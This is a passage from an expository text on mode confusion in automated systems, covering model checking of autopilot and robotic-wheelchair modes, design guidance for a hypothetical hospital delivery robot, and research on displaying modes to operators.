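Bredereke and Lankenau tried their definition on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair at the University of Bremen. It was an ordinary electric wheelchair with a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder added. The rider steers with a joystick, but if something is in the way, the software makes a series of uncommanded transitions, taking over, steering round the obstacle and then turning back to the original heading.

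The mental model came from Lankenau himself, who had driven the wheelchair a great deal. The two researchers wrote down what he believed the wheelchair would do before they worked through its program code, so that the code would not influence his answers. They also simplified the details, for example by grouping speeds from 42 centimetres per second backwards to 84 forwards into "standstill", "slow" and "fast".

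They found three mismatches:

- On a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards and may come close to something behind the rider's head. The wheelchair then brakes or changes course for no reason that the rider can see. The researchers noticed this while they were describing the rider's senses, before they ran any search.
- A rider can push the joystick forward and then to the right before feeling the wheelchair respond to the first command. The computer found this one, but it hardly matters at 6 kilometres an hour.
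- Lankenau believed that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped. In fact, the rider can turn them while it is standing still. A rider who doesn't know this may start turning too late to get past a nearby obstacle.

The last mismatch is the most informative because Lankenau knew the wheelchair well and had even read its code, yet he had simplified a rule without noticing, much as Javaux would predict.

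After dealing with the three mismatches, Bredereke and Lankenau ran the search again over about 100,000 combined states and found no further disagreement. They describe this as a proof, but it applies only to Lankenau's beliefs. They had removed the mismatches by correcting the model of the rider or adding an assumption about the rider's senses. They suggested a warning light and a better display but did not change the wheelchair, so a new rider would still have the problems they had removed from the model.

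Their definition leads to four causes of mode confusion, one for each place where the comparison can go wrong. The delivery robot could produce all of them:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge of the machine | The supervisor believes that "resume" always continues the delivery |
| Leaving out something that matters for safety | The supervisor knows the battery rule but thinks of it as housekeeping, and ignores it when sending blood samples |
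| Wrong observation | The supervisor is watching another robot when the battery runs low |
| A slip in applying correct knowledge | The supervisor knows the rule and saw the warning, but has forgotten it by the time of pressing "resume" |

### Model checking an autopilot

The automated search, called model checking, explores every situation that a set of rules can produce. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrates it on an automation surprise from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

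An MD-88 crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected that altitude, which armed the autopilot to stop there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, which switched off the armed setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, with nothing left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only warning was that one window of the mode display went blank. The MD-11's most complicated transition, from altitude capture (levelling off) back to vertical speed, is much the same.

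Rushby's analysis has four steps:

1. Describe the machine. Rushby used two variables, the vertical mode and whether altitude capture was armed. Four rules covered what the pilot could select, and two covered the aircraft coming near the selected altitude and reaching it. He left out the actual heights and speeds.
2. Describe the belief. It needed only one variable, which was whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. In the pilot's mind, arming the capture turns this on, and it stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it.
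3. Define agreement. The pilot should expect the aircraft to stop exactly when the capture is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off.
4. Run both descriptions together. Each event updates the machine and the belief at the same time and produces a new pair. The program tries every event from every pair it reaches, until it finds a disagreement or has no new pairs left to try.

The program found the captain's problem in about a quarter of a second and printed the shortest sequence of events that leads to it: arming the capture, coming near the altitude, then selecting vertical speed.

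Rushby then tried a repair that Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Everett Palmer of NASA had proposed after studying the same autopilot by hand. With this change, the capture would stay armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The program found a new disagreement, because pressing altitude hold on the way up would now cancel the capture without the pilot expecting it. Rushby fixed that too, and the program found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off, the pilot would believe the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After a further change, the search finished with no disagreement.

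Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but had not reported the one the program found. A designer who changes one of a robot's rules should therefore rerun the whole search, however small the change.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the belief at any moment, which caused many disagreements. He then added a light showing whether the capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action. With both changes, the pilot's belief was correct after each action. That assumption is optimistic, given how often the pilots in the eye-tracking study missed changes on their mode display.

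Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, and the example had only seven to 14 states. But model checkers in other fields routinely handle tens of millions, so size alone is unlikely to prevent their use on a robot's modes.

Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined the search with Javaux's theory. They examined a protection on the Airbus A320 that could make a descending aircraft climb, much as the A310 did at Orly. Pilots almost never see this transition, so the researchers left it out of the pilot's model, and the search found the mismatch. It found no problem in a different design, which slowed the descent instead of changing the mode. Airbus had already adopted that design after several incidents, so the analysis reconstructed a known problem, but it suggests that a designer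 could have found it before the aircraft flew.

### A search on the delivery robot

The same method works by hand on a small part of the delivery robot's rules. In this example, the robot is taking blood samples to the laboratory, and we consider only three events: the supervisor presses "park now", the battery drops to 15 percent, or the supervisor presses "resume". The supervisor believes that "resume" always continues the delivery.

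Starting with both sides in agreement, the search produces these pairs:

| Pair | How it arises | What the robot is doing | What the supervisor believes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Driving to the laboratory | Driving to the laboratory | Yes |
| 2 | "Park now" in pair 1 | Parked by the supervisor | Parked | Yes |
| 3 | Low battery in pair 1 | Parked by the battery rule | Parked | Yes |
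| 4 | "Resume" in pair 3 | Returning to base to charge | Driving to the laboratory | No |

Pressing "resume" in pair 2 leads back to pair 1, so the shortest route to a disagreement is a low battery followed by "resume".

In pair 4, the robot is in deliver mode, as the supervisor believes, and only the destination differs. A search that compared only mode names would miss this difference.

The search also makes the designer consider combinations that no rule covers. Suppose the supervisor parks the robot at 16 percent charge, and the battery then drops to 15 percent. No rule determines whether the robot's stored reason for being parked should change. If it doesn't change, "resume" will send the robot on its way with a low battery, and since the charge has already passed 15 percent, nothing will make it park again. The robot could then run flat in the corridor because of a fault in the rules,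 whatever the supervisor believes.

A search like this may also find sequences that can't happen in practice, because it ignores distances and speeds. Simulation can help rule these out. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the two methods to look for automation surprises early in design.

### Checking the rules and the screen

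Some checks don't need a detailed model of the supervisor's beliefs. Leveson and her colleagues compiled a list of design features that tend to cause mode confusion, which a reviewer can look for directly in the machine's rules. Rushby counted about 15 items on it, and Bredereke and Lankenau give six broad categories. The delivery robot has an example of each:

| Design flaw | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
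| Ambiguous interface | The screen shows "park" for three different states |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The robot pulls aside for a trolley in deliver but not in reroute |
| Indirect mode transitions | The robot turns round after 20 seconds without a command |
| Lack of feedback | Nothing tells the supervisor where "resume" will send the robot |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The supervisor can't make a robot with a low battery finish an urgent delivery |
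| Unintended side effects | "Resume" can change the destination as well as the mode |

Going through such a list is quick, but it finds only the kinds of problem that somebody has met before. Some of the items are also useful features. The purpose of reroute mode, for example, is to let the robot turn round without a command. An entry in the table is therefore a reason to look more closely at the design, but not necessarily to change it.

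Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method to judge whether an interface shows enough. They pair each machine state with the user's model of it, which comes from the display and the manual, and look for three kinds of mismatch. In an error state, the user's model has the machine in the wrong mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user's model. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine won't make, as when the 737 pilot believes the altitude hold switch will work during the final approach.

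In a semi-automatic car gearbox, for example, the driver moves a lever between low, medium and high, and the car changes gear by itself within each range. If the driver pushes the lever up from low, the car goes to medium if it is in first or second gear, but to high if it is in third. If the dashboard shows only "low", the driver has to count the gear changes by ear to know which will happen.

Two states can share a label only if every later command and event has the same effect in both. "Park now" and "park at next bay" lead to the same kind of stop, so their parked states can share a label, but a stop for low battery needs its own label. Degani and Heymann also devised a procedure that merges states wherever this is safe, producing the simplest adequate display and the matching instructions for the manual.

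Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur built on this work in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, where they applied a test called full control to a realistic autopilot model. The test requires the user to know exactly which commands are available at each moment, and to expect at least every response the machine could give. This is a sensible compromise for supervisors, who need to know precisely what their buttons can do but can tolerate some doubt about when a bed will move.

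In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for ambiguities in a car system's specification that could confuse drivers. They found 23 transitions for which the specification did not determine what the system would do, so two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that behaved differently. In another check, they found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed. A robot maker could run both kinds of check before building anything.

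### Reading the rules instead

A simpler idea is to give people the robot's formal rules and let them judge for themselves. Researchers often argue that people can easily interpret such rules, at least compared with a neural network. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people.

So they ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach the flag within 20 seconds". Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a set of rules for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they also had to say whether the rules allowed a loss or couldn't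 be met at all.

The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20. Half of the rule sets in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

People tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all possible plans. Wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous mistake for anyone approving a robot, because it means overlooking the cases in which the robot fails.

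Accuracy did not differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, as indented English and as decision trees, although people preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

The result shows that a hospital manager reading the rules and finding nothing wrong is little evidence that the robot is safe. It doesn't show that supervisors can't learn a short list of modes, because the task was new to everyone and harder than predicting what the robot will do next, which is a supervisor's usual task. A model checker is good at checking every possible plan. It can then give people one concrete sequence of events to judge, which is probably much easier than judging the rules as a whole.

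### Where the belief model comes from

The main weakness of the method is that the belief model is a guess. Engineers can describe a machine because they designed it, but Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that a model of the human is considerably harder to build. Askarpour (2020) doubts in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* that a completely realistic one is a reasonable goal.

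Beliefs also change as people learn and forget, and people may act on beliefs that differ from the ones they report in an interview. If the search finds no disagreement, that result applies only to the beliefs that somebody wrote down.

Rushby answers that a designer need only try plausible beliefs, without knowing what any particular person thinks, because a design that conflicts with a plausible belief deserves attention anyway. This is a good argument for using the method to find problems, but not for using it to show that there are none.

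Training material is the easiest place to find what a supervisor might plausibly believe about the robot. A designer can write the manual as a set of rules, check them against the robot's behaviour, and correct the manual wherever the two differ. The designer can then simplify the rules as people probably will, as Rushby also suggests, by removing rules that rarely apply and conditions that are nearly always met. Some researchers whose work Askarpour reviews go further and build separate models of naive and experienced users.

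Experts can help, but their judgement is uneven. Crow and colleagues describe a study in which seven Airbus instructors and test pilots considered 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. They rated each condition from 1 to 4 for how important it was for a pilot to know. To engage both autopilots, for example, a pilot has to press two buttons, which they rated 3.8, and the aircraft must be banked at less than 40 degrees, which they rated only 1.5. The conditions rated 2.5 or higher are a candidate for the least that a pilot can safely know.

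The experts agreed about some transitions and differed widely about others. They relied on their memories of incidents, so they could easily miss an unusual combination such as the A320's unexpected climb. Crow and colleagues therefore proposed running the shortened model through the search to find out whether any of the omissions matter. A hospital could use the same approach to decide which of the robot's rules its supervisors have to learn.

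Supervisors themselves are probably the best source on what they believe about the robot. An interviewer can go through the mode diagram one arrow at a time and ask what the robot would do, without showing the diagram or suggesting an answer. Lankenau's interview is a reminder to record these beliefs before anyone explains the real rules. A prediction test can then show whether supervisors' predictions match what they told the interviewer.

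The designer should write a separate model for each common pattern of answers and run the search on each, instead of averaging the answers. If half of the supervisors believe that "resume" always continues the delivery and the other half believe that it always sends the robot to charge, an average wouldn't match what any of them believes.

Even an accurate model of the supervisor's beliefs leaves out attention. Rushby acknowledges that his method doesn't address the difficulty of recalling the right model or of keeping up with too many demands at once. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson, whose criticism Bredereke and Lankenau discuss, add that people tend to notice what confirms the mode they already have in mind. A supervisor who is sure that the robot is on its way to the laboratory may look at a map that shows it going the other way and not notice.

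After a software update, the designer can reuse the belief models to compare the new rules with every recorded belief, probably within minutes. The designer can then retest people only on the situations where a new disagreement appears.

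## Removing modes and branches

When supervisors believe something false about a robot, its designer can teach them the real rule, show the rule on the screen or change the robot. Changing the robot is a sensible first option because nobody has to learn, notice or remember a rule that no longer exists, so this also helps supervisors who missed the training.

Experts largely agree on the general advice to keep automation simple. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) developed principles for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They want people to be able to predict what automation will do, and expect simplicity to help. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) warns that a system built to cover more situations or modes can become harder to understand and predict. Endsley, who signed that document as the Air Force's chief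 scientist, also drew up principles with Debra Jones for managing complexity, which include limiting logic branches and keeping a system's logic consistent. The designer still has to work out which modes or branches to remove from a particular robot, and what the robot will then be unable to do.

### How pilots simplify for themselves

People who oversee a complicated machine will simplify it themselves if the designer doesn't. Vakil and Hansman tentatively identified, from conversations, three ways that pilots do this.

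Some pilots ignore whole groups of modes, such as those that follow the vertical part of the programmed flight plan. Others stick to a fixed sequence of steps. After changing the target altitude, for example, a pilot may also reset the speed mode and select the vertical mode again, because the whole sequence always has the same result. Pilots who move to a new aircraft may learn only the differences, telling themselves that a mode works as it did on the 737, "except" for some detail.

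Some airlines also simplify by removing large parts of the automation from what their pilots use, and others write procedures to work around a known fault. On the MD-80, changing the speed while the autopilot was holding an altitude could switch it to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft would then drift slowly away from that altitude. Pilots learned to select altitude hold again after every speed change, so they didn't have to check whether the fault had occurred. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes an Australian survey in which pilots reported entering false data to make the automation do what they wanted.

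These habits work well on ordinary days, but the automation may still enter a mode that the pilot ignores, and do so on its own. Pilots are most likely to forget emergency modes, because they rarely see them, and the rules of these modes often differ from the everyday ones. The pilot may then have to work out how a forgotten mode behaves when there is least time to do it.

Vakil and Hansman suspect that a simplified mental model contributed to the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The crew accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. They pushed the nose down to continue the landing and believed they had disengaged the mode, but the autopilot kept adjusting the tail for a climb. When they abandoned the landing, the aircraft pitched up violently, stalled and crashed.

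A designer can simplify more safely than a pilot, because a mode that the designer deletes can't come back in an emergency.

### Dropping functions and merging modes

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003) recommends minimising the number of modes. Extra modes give users more to remember, as Sarter and Woods also concluded.

The easiest modes to remove are those nobody needs. Records of the robot's trips can help to find them. Vakil and Hansman demonstrate this with data Degani collected on mode changes during ordinary passenger flights in a Boeing 757. They compared the transitions he observed with those the autopilot allowed, and listed the ones that were possible but did not appear in his data. They suggest deleting any that are no longer necessary from the next generation of aircraft and giving pilots extra training on the rest.

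Records alone can't show whether a function is unnecessary or only rare. Switches to go-around mode seldom appear in such data, but an airliner needs that mode. A delivery robot might work for years without encountering a fire alarm and still need a rule for one. Before deleting anything, the designer should therefore consult the people who deal with unusual events, such as night staff and fire wardens.

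The next step is to merge modes that differ only in a numeric setting, such as driving speed. Two modes are good candidates if every command and event has the same effect in both.

Keeping separate modes for nearly the same job can be dangerous. In January 1992 an A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to Gawron, the crew had put the autopilot in a mode that descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of one that descended at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The two displays looked very similar, and the crew did not recognise the problem in time. They could not have confused the modes if the autopilot had offered only one way to specify a descent. But without the angle mode, the autopilot could not have held a chosen angle to the ground, which was why that mode was added.

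Merging only the names makes things worse, as the delivery robot's three kinds of "park" show.

### Giving each command one effect

Once the list of modes is short, the designer can check what each command does in all of them. The FAA requires automated systems to interact with their users in a highly consistent way. The FAA gives the example of STARS, a new air traffic control system whose original version had one interface for full service and a different one for emergencies, so controllers would have had to learn both. The project's human-factors team recommended that the two interfaces use the same commands and colour or symbol codes.

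Even a single knob can have inconsistent effects. Vakil and Hansman tested several airliners in simulators, starting each in a descent from 33,000 feet with 29,000 feet as the selected altitude. As the aircraft passed 31,000 feet, they turned the altitude knob at different speeds to select 35,000 feet.

| How they turned the knob | Boeing 737-500 | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Kept descending | Kept descending |
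| About one click a second | Began to level off, then went back to descending | Kept descending |
| Slowly | Levelled off near 31,000 feet | Kept descending |

Consistent behaviour is easier to learn, but it can still be bad. The 737's response depended on the undocumented two-second timer behind its altitude knob. The A320 was easier to predict, although Vakil and Hansman suspected that it might behave like the 737 in some conditions they had not found. But the A320 was flying away from the altitude its pilot had selected, and no other altitude was set for it to level off at.

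On the delivery robot, "resume" is the obvious command to fix. The designer can make it continue the delivery if the battery is above 15 percent and do nothing otherwise, and add a separate "go and charge" button that always sends the robot to the charging station. The supervisor still has to learn the low-battery exception, but a robot that stays where it is does less harm than one that drives off in the wrong direction with blood samples.

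The new rule depends on the battery's current charge instead of the stored reason for parking. This also fixes a problem that the search of the robot's rules found, in which a robot parked at 16 percent could later set off with too little charge.

### Asking before a transition

A designer can turn many uncommanded transitions into requests. After 20 seconds behind a bed, for instance, the delivery robot could ask whether to find another route, then wait for the answer. The supervisor would no longer have to know the 20-second rule to avoid being surprised. O'Hara and colleagues call this "operation by consent".

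An NRC guideline for computer interfaces applies similar reasoning to modes in which a user might lose data. Software should not enter such a mode automatically, and it may be better to have no such mode. Instead of a "delete" mode, for example, a designer can provide a single delete command that asks for confirmation when it would erase a lot. The robot's drawer lock could work the same way, with the supervisor confirming each opening and no lasting "unlocked" mode that someone might forget.

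Asking for permission only works when the robot has time to wait for an answer. The Air Force describes a system on the F-16 fighter that takes control at the last possible instant before the aircraft would hit the ground, flies it clear and then returns control to the pilot. By then, a request would come too late. The delivery robot's emergency brake has to act without permission for the same reason.

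Requests also take up the supervisor's attention and may arrive when the supervisor is busy. The designer needs a rule for unanswered requests. If the robot turns round anyway after a minute, it has only delayed the uncommanded transition.

### Using one fallback for faults

Faults are rare, so supervisors get little practice at predicting how a robot will respond to them. If a blocked wheel, a lost connection and a failed camera each trigger a different behaviour, most supervisors will never have seen any of the three. The designer can instead make every fault trigger the same simple behaviour. O'Hara and colleagues similarly recommend that automation "degrade safely and straightforwardly" when it can no longer perform reliably, and alert people in good time.

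The delivery robot's fallback would be to park by the wall and alert the supervisor. The supervisor could predict this without knowing what had failed.

A single response won't suit every place. Parking is a poor choice in a lift or in front of a fire door, so the designer may need an exception that moves the robot clear first. Each exception gives supervisors another branch to learn, and a robot with a failed wheel may not be able to move clear anyway.

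Airbus made a similar trade-off when it changed how the A320 responds when the pilot raises the selected altitude above the aircraft during one kind of descent. Early A320s began to climb towards the new altitude, so, according to Vakil and Hansman, an accidental turn of the knob could cause a large change in pitch and power. Later ones keep descending at their current rate, which disturbs the crew and passengers less but leaves the pilot to end the descent.

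### Deleting conditions that rarely matter

Conditions that are nearly always met come last because they are the hardest to remove safely. If Javaux is right that people forget such conditions, removing one makes the robot behave as its supervisors would come to expect anyway.

An MD-11 accident near Westerly, Rhode Island, in July 1996 shows how an obscure condition can cause harm. As the autopilot began to level off after a descent, the first officer moved the vertical-speed wheel seven times. Each movement blocked the levelling-off for two seconds, and the aircraft descended through its assigned altitude. The captain pulled the nose up sharply by hand. One passenger was seriously injured, and another passenger and two flight attendants had minor injuries. Investigators learned that the airline's operations and training staff had not known about the delay.

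The timer on the Boeing airliners in the simulator tests let a pilot turn the altitude knob quickly past the aircraft's present height without making the aircraft level off there. Without the timer, some pilots would instead have been surprised by the aircraft levelling off. A designer therefore needs to find out why a condition exists before deleting it, which is difficult if nobody wrote down the reason. Vakil and Hansman recommend that designers record the reasons for their decisions as they make them.

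Sometimes the designer can replace a condition with a single value that is acceptable everywhere. Suppose the delivery robot waits 20 seconds behind an obstacle in most places, but 40 seconds beside a lift because people there take longer to move. If it waited 40 seconds everywhere, it would lose a little time in each blocked corridor, but supervisors would have only one number to remember.

### A simpler delivery robot

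The robot's yield mode scored V = 6 on Vakil and Hansman's measure, for three conditions and three possible ends. The most drastic simplification is to delete reroute mode. The robot then waits at the side of the corridor until the path clears or something makes it park. After 20 seconds it alerts the supervisor but doesn't move. Only two conditions and two ends remain:

V = 2 + 0 + 2 = 4

The deletion also simplifies the rest of the robot. "Resume" now has two meanings instead of three, even before the designer adds a separate button for charging.

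| Leaving | V before | V after |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 4 | 4 |
| Yield | 6 | 4 |
| Reroute | 6 | Mode removed |
| Park | 7 | 5 |

The number of possible mode changes falls from nine to five. The designer also no longer needs to write the missing rule for a rerouting robot that meets a second trolley.

However, the robot can no longer find its own way round an obstacle. In the invented figures from the prediction test, 900 of 980 obstacles moved within 20 seconds. The robot found another way round 70 of the remaining 80 and got stuck behind ten. If ten robots each met 50 obstacles a day, the supervisor would have to deal with about 41 blockages a day instead of five. For each blockage that didn't clear, someone would have to phone the ward or move the bed. One person could perhaps manage that for ten robots, but 50 robots would produce about 200 alerts a day.

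The hospital might therefore prefer to keep reroute mode and have the robot ask permission before rerouting. The supervisor would still get 41 alerts, but could answer most of them by pressing a button. This version of yield has four conditions, because the path must stay blocked for 20 seconds and the supervisor must approve. Its score goes up to 7, but the robot no longer turns round without warning.

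Two of the other improvements also leave the score unchanged. Sending five faults to one fallback gives a score of 10 (five conditions, four extra branches and one end), the same as sending them to five different behaviours (five conditions and five ends). Splitting "resume" into two buttons leaves the simplified park mode at 5, even though the old button caused more than half of the expected harm in the prediction test. The designer should therefore judge a simplification by repeating that test.

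### Writing the description before the software

Vakil and Hansman originally hoped to produce a short list of guidelines for designers, but found that designers already had many of them, such as to be consistent, simple and transparent. They decided it would be better to change how designers worked. Engineers normally build a system first, and someone then writes training material to explain it, so awkward rules in the software make the training material awkward too.

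Their alternative, the Operator Directed Process, starts with the explanation:

1. The designers work out which functions people need in the place where they will use the system.
2. They write an "automation model", which is a description of the system's behaviour that its operators can use. It has to explain everything that matters in operation, including emergencies.
3. They write the training material and operating procedures from this description.
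4. They specify the software from the training material.
5. Whoever approves the finished system compares it with the description and the training material, as well as with the software specification.
6. Anyone who changes the system later checks the change against the description.

If the description becomes too complicated for operators, the designers simplify the system or limit what it does. If the engineers can't build something as described, they have to change the description first and consider how the change affects training. In the hospital, the designer would begin by writing a page for supervisors about what the robot does. A sentence explaining the three effects of "resume" would look odd on that page, and the designer could fix the button before anyone programmed it.

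Vakil and Hansman tried the process on a handheld device for hospital doctors. The doctors had been writing a billing code for each patient on a paper card, and the device's automation model was a smarter stack of cards. Eleven doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital used it for two weeks. All thought ten minutes of training was enough, and about 90 percent found the device easy to use.

This is weak evidence for the process. Vakil and Hansman acknowledge that they had no comparison with a device developed in the usual way. The doctors also received the handheld computers as payment, which may have made their answers more favourable. The study measured how much the doctors used and liked the device, but not whether they could predict what it would do. The device also did not act on its own, so it could not surprise them in the way a robot can.

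The developers did not fully follow the process either. They designed the device from sketches of its screens and left most of the documentation until the end. Vakil and Hansman concluded that the automation model was the critical part and that the training material mattered less than they had expected, at least for a small system.

Their account of the work is more informative than the survey. Programmers regularly found cases the sketches didn't cover, such as a doctor selecting a box and then scrolling it off the screen. They referred these cases to an engineer who worked closely with the doctors, so that the device would handle unusual situations by the same logic as ordinary ones. When the team finally wrote the manual, they found some small inconsistencies and corrected the device instead of documenting them. A robot's designer could benefit in the same way by writing the manual early,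 when corrections are easier to make.

### How much of the advice rests on experiments

The calculator experiment provides some support for consistency, although the students' earlier experience may explain part of the result. The survey of pilots' difficult transitions and the assembly-line game indirectly support the advice to limit branches.

The advice to minimise the number of modes rests mostly on expert judgement. The FAA refers to earlier publications but describes no experiment comparing the same system with more and fewer modes. The calculator experiment didn't test this, because both designs had four modes. The recommendations to use requests and a single fallback also come mainly from experts' reasoning and from accidents. Nobody has shown how much either would improve a supervisor's predictions of a robot's behaviour.

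Regulators use expert guidance anyway. NRC staff, for example, evaluate the screens and controls of nuclear plants against the agency's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. This is reasonable when the alternative is no standard, but O'Hara and colleagues point out that many of the studies behind their own guidance used students doing fairly simple tasks. It is still uncertain how well those results apply to trained operators of complex plants or to people who supervise robots.

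### When more modes are better

Modes exist because situations differ. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a navigation device with separate modes for driving and walking. Drivers have to obey one-way streets and pedestrians don't, so a single mode would either send drivers the wrong way down some streets or send pedestrians on detours. The pilots in the Australian survey reported difficulty selecting modes and keeping track of them, but they did not think their aircraft had too much automation.

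Giving the supervisor more to do also has mixed effects. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), another review for the NRC, discusses a trade-off that the psychologist Christopher Wickens found by combining the results of earlier studies. Higher degrees of automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed, because people had stopped monitoring it closely. A robot that occasionally asks for permission might therefore keep its supervisor better informed than one that never needs help, but the supervisor with 200 alerts a day would probably start approving them without looking.

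Adaptive automation is the most direct challenge to the advice to keep automation simple. It changes how much of the work it does, for example by taking over more tasks when the operator is overloaded. The operator therefore has more configurations to learn, and the system may switch between them without a command. O'Hara and Higgins nevertheless found that adaptive automation generally improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. They suggest that people learn more about a system when they experience it at several levels of automation.

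The finding deserves some weight, but most of the studies used inexperienced people and greatly simplified systems. Some compared adaptive automation only with manual control, so they couldn't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of automating the task. Gawron describes a 1991 experiment with 24 students in which the improvement was significant only in the early trials and then shrank.

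O'Hara and Higgins also warn of problems much like those that modes cause. Too many configurations may be hard to understand, unexpected changes can interrupt people's work, and someone who doesn't know which tasks are now theirs can make something like a mode error.

The Air Force proposes a compromise in which people and software pass tasks back and forth, but the person normally chooses how much the software does. The software takes over by itself only in limited cases, such as when there is very little time or lives are in immediate danger. A robot designed this way could have many modes but rarely switch between them without a command.

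Adaptive automation can also switch back and forth between configurations when a measurement stays close to the threshold for a change. If someone chatting in a corridor kept stepping in and out of the delivery robot's two-metre limit, the robot could switch between yield and deliver every second. The designer could prevent this by requiring the path to stay clear for three seconds before the robot sets off. That rule adds a condition and raises the score by one, but it makes the robot easier to predict.

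## Showing the current mode and teaching the rules that remain

Even a simplified robot keeps some rules that its supervisor can get wrong. The hospital may decide to keep reroute mode, for instance, because without it 50 robots would produce more alerts than one person can handle. The designer can show the supervisor on screen what the robot is doing, teach the remaining rules in advance, or do both. A screen can supply facts that training can't, such as why a particular robot has just stopped. Training matters most when the supervisor needs to know a rule before looking at the screen, or has to decide whether to look at all.

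### What the screen has to show

Vakil and Hansman list the questions that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" People can answer only the first question from a mode label, and they have to remember what the label means.

They list four things pilots need to know: the current mode, the modes the automation expects to enter, where it will enter them, and what the current settings will lead to. For a robot, the designer should add the cause of the current mode, since the delivery robot's "park" meant three different things. The screen should also show any limit that affects what the supervisor can ask for.

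This is how it might look for the delivery robot, if the designer has already split "resume" into two buttons:

| Mode | Cause | Next change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | On its way to the laboratory | Parks at bay 6, as requested at 09:42 | Enough charge for 40 minutes |
| Yield | Bed ahead | Turns round in 12 seconds unless the path clears | Can't tell when the bed will move |
| Reroute | Corridor blocked | Delivers if it finds another way, otherwise parks | Can't search until it reaches the junction |
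| Park | Battery at 14 percent | Waits for "go and charge" | "Resume" does nothing at this charge |

The first row would help a supervisor who starts a shift after a colleague has pressed "park at next bay". The second would let someone who doesn't know the 20-second rule predict the turn correctly.

A display can show some future changes more reliably than others. The robot can predict when its own timer will run out, but not when a porter will move the bed. Vakil and Hansman found the same difficulty in aircraft, where it is hard to predict accurately when a protection against flying too fast or too slowly will take over. Designers should therefore word uncertain predictions as conditions ("unless the path clears").

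With ten robots on the map, this table would need 40 entries, which is too many to follow. The display should probably show full details only for a robot that the supervisor has selected or that needs help, and just the mode and its cause for the rest.

### Why people miss a small label

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes an experiment in which 12 airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches, commanding a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, the experimenter secretly selected the mode that holds a rate of descent instead, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well below its intended path, although they had a head-up display as well as the ordinary instruments. After the same confusion contributed to an accident, Airbus modified the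 A320 to make the difference between these two modes more obvious.

A pilot who has just selected a mode has little reason to check its label, and a change of a few letters is easy to overlook. Highlighting the change doesn't fully solve this. In Boeing research quoted in AeroSafety World, pilots missed many changes even though a green box marked them.

Reading the mode label may not help either. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on how to show people an automated system's mode. It quotes two aviation researchers who consider the usual three- or four-letter mode code a poor display, because pilots have to remember what it implies for the flight.

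A literature review of work published since 2011 covered 103 of the 1,051 papers found in its search: 45 on aviation, 42 on automated driving and only 16 on robots. Most displays in these papers showed the mode in words, often with symbols, and different systems used different words for similar modes. Some also used flashing lights, sounds or vibration, and one car released a scent.

Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found that many existing displays are too simple to represent everything the automation can do. Designers often created them for simpler systems and didn't expand them as functions were added. But richer displays risk overloading people, and sound and vibration had drawbacks as alternatives. Sounds are hard to hear in a noisy cockpit, and some pilots rejected them as the main signal. In one study, vibration in the steering wheel worsened drivers' responses.

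The review also found no direct way to measure whether someone is aware of the current mode. Researchers use questionnaires about the situation in general, watch how people react, or track their eyes. Eye-tracking can show that a driver looked at the symbol for automated driving, but not that the driver understood who was supposed to be steering. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators or laboratories, and the only long-term study of everyday use followed Tesla drivers for six months. The review is therefore more useful as a record of what designers have tried than as evidence of what works.

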